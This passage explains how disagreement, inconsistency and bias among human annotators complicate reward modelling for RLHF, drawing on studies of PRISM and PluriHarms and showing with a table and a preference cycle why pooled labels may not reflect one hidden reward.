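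Disagreement also depends on the question. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model's predictions with estimates of how users would divide. The correlation was 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer, such as the capital of France, and 0.57 on prompts with several acceptable answers, such as the best season of the year. On datasets the reward model had not seen in training, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.25. The correlation was almost the same whether or not the two answers were paraphrases of each other.

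The study is small, with 150 pairs, and its reported group sizes don't add up. Its "users" were three annotators who guessed how ten people would split. Still, the pattern suggests that a simulated annotator that uses a reward model as the hidden reward may strongly favour one answer to a subjective question when real users are divided.

People also contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, responses from people who have no real preference but answer anyway. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency,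 the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases.

### One noisy reward or several rewards

Suppose 73 per cent of labels favour answer A over answer B. At least three kinds of population would produce this result.

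| Population | How to simulate it | Same person agrees when asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same reward and makes errors | gap of 1, rationality coefficient of 1 | 61% |
| People have different rewards and make no errors | 73% always choose A, 27% always choose B | 100% |
| Some people have no preference | 46% always choose A, 54% toss a coin | 73% |

A learner that gets one label from each person cannot tell these populations apart. Simulating the first requires one hidden reward and an error formula. For the second, the program must start by drawing a person whose hidden reward stays the same across queries, so that someone who likes short answers keeps choosing them. For the third, it must flip labels half the time for some people or prompts, however large the reward gap.

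The repeated ratings in PRISM show that fixed personal rewards cannot explain all the disagreement. A single noisy reward can't explain it all either if users have different tastes. AlpacaFarm's experiment shows that random flips can reproduce over-optimisation, but other faults in a reward model can also cause it, so the experiment doesn't settle what causes the disagreement.

When annotators have different rewards, there may be no single hidden reward to recover. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No single reward can produce these majorities under logistic choice or with a flip rate below one half. A Bradley–Terry learner would score all three answers equally. If the first group supplied twice as many labels as each of the others, the learner would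 rank A first, even though each group's ranking was unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a score learned from pooled labels depends on who was sampled and how the labels were combined, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, lists other influences on real labels that the Bradley–Terry formula omits, including fatigue, task instructions and the rater's expertise. One remedy is to add separate parameters for each annotator and each question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is possible but argue that different kinds of response need different treatment. A random answer from someone with no opinion contains no information about values, but an answer that depends on the wording contains some, as long as the wording stays fixed.

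Annotators' errors also appear to be asymmetric. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

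General leniency would not affect pairwise labels, because they depend only on the difference in reward between the two answers. A bias affects them when it favours one answer over the other, for instance because of its phrasing. To simulate such a bias, an experimenter would have to include phrasing in the annotator's score but not in the reward used to grade the learner.
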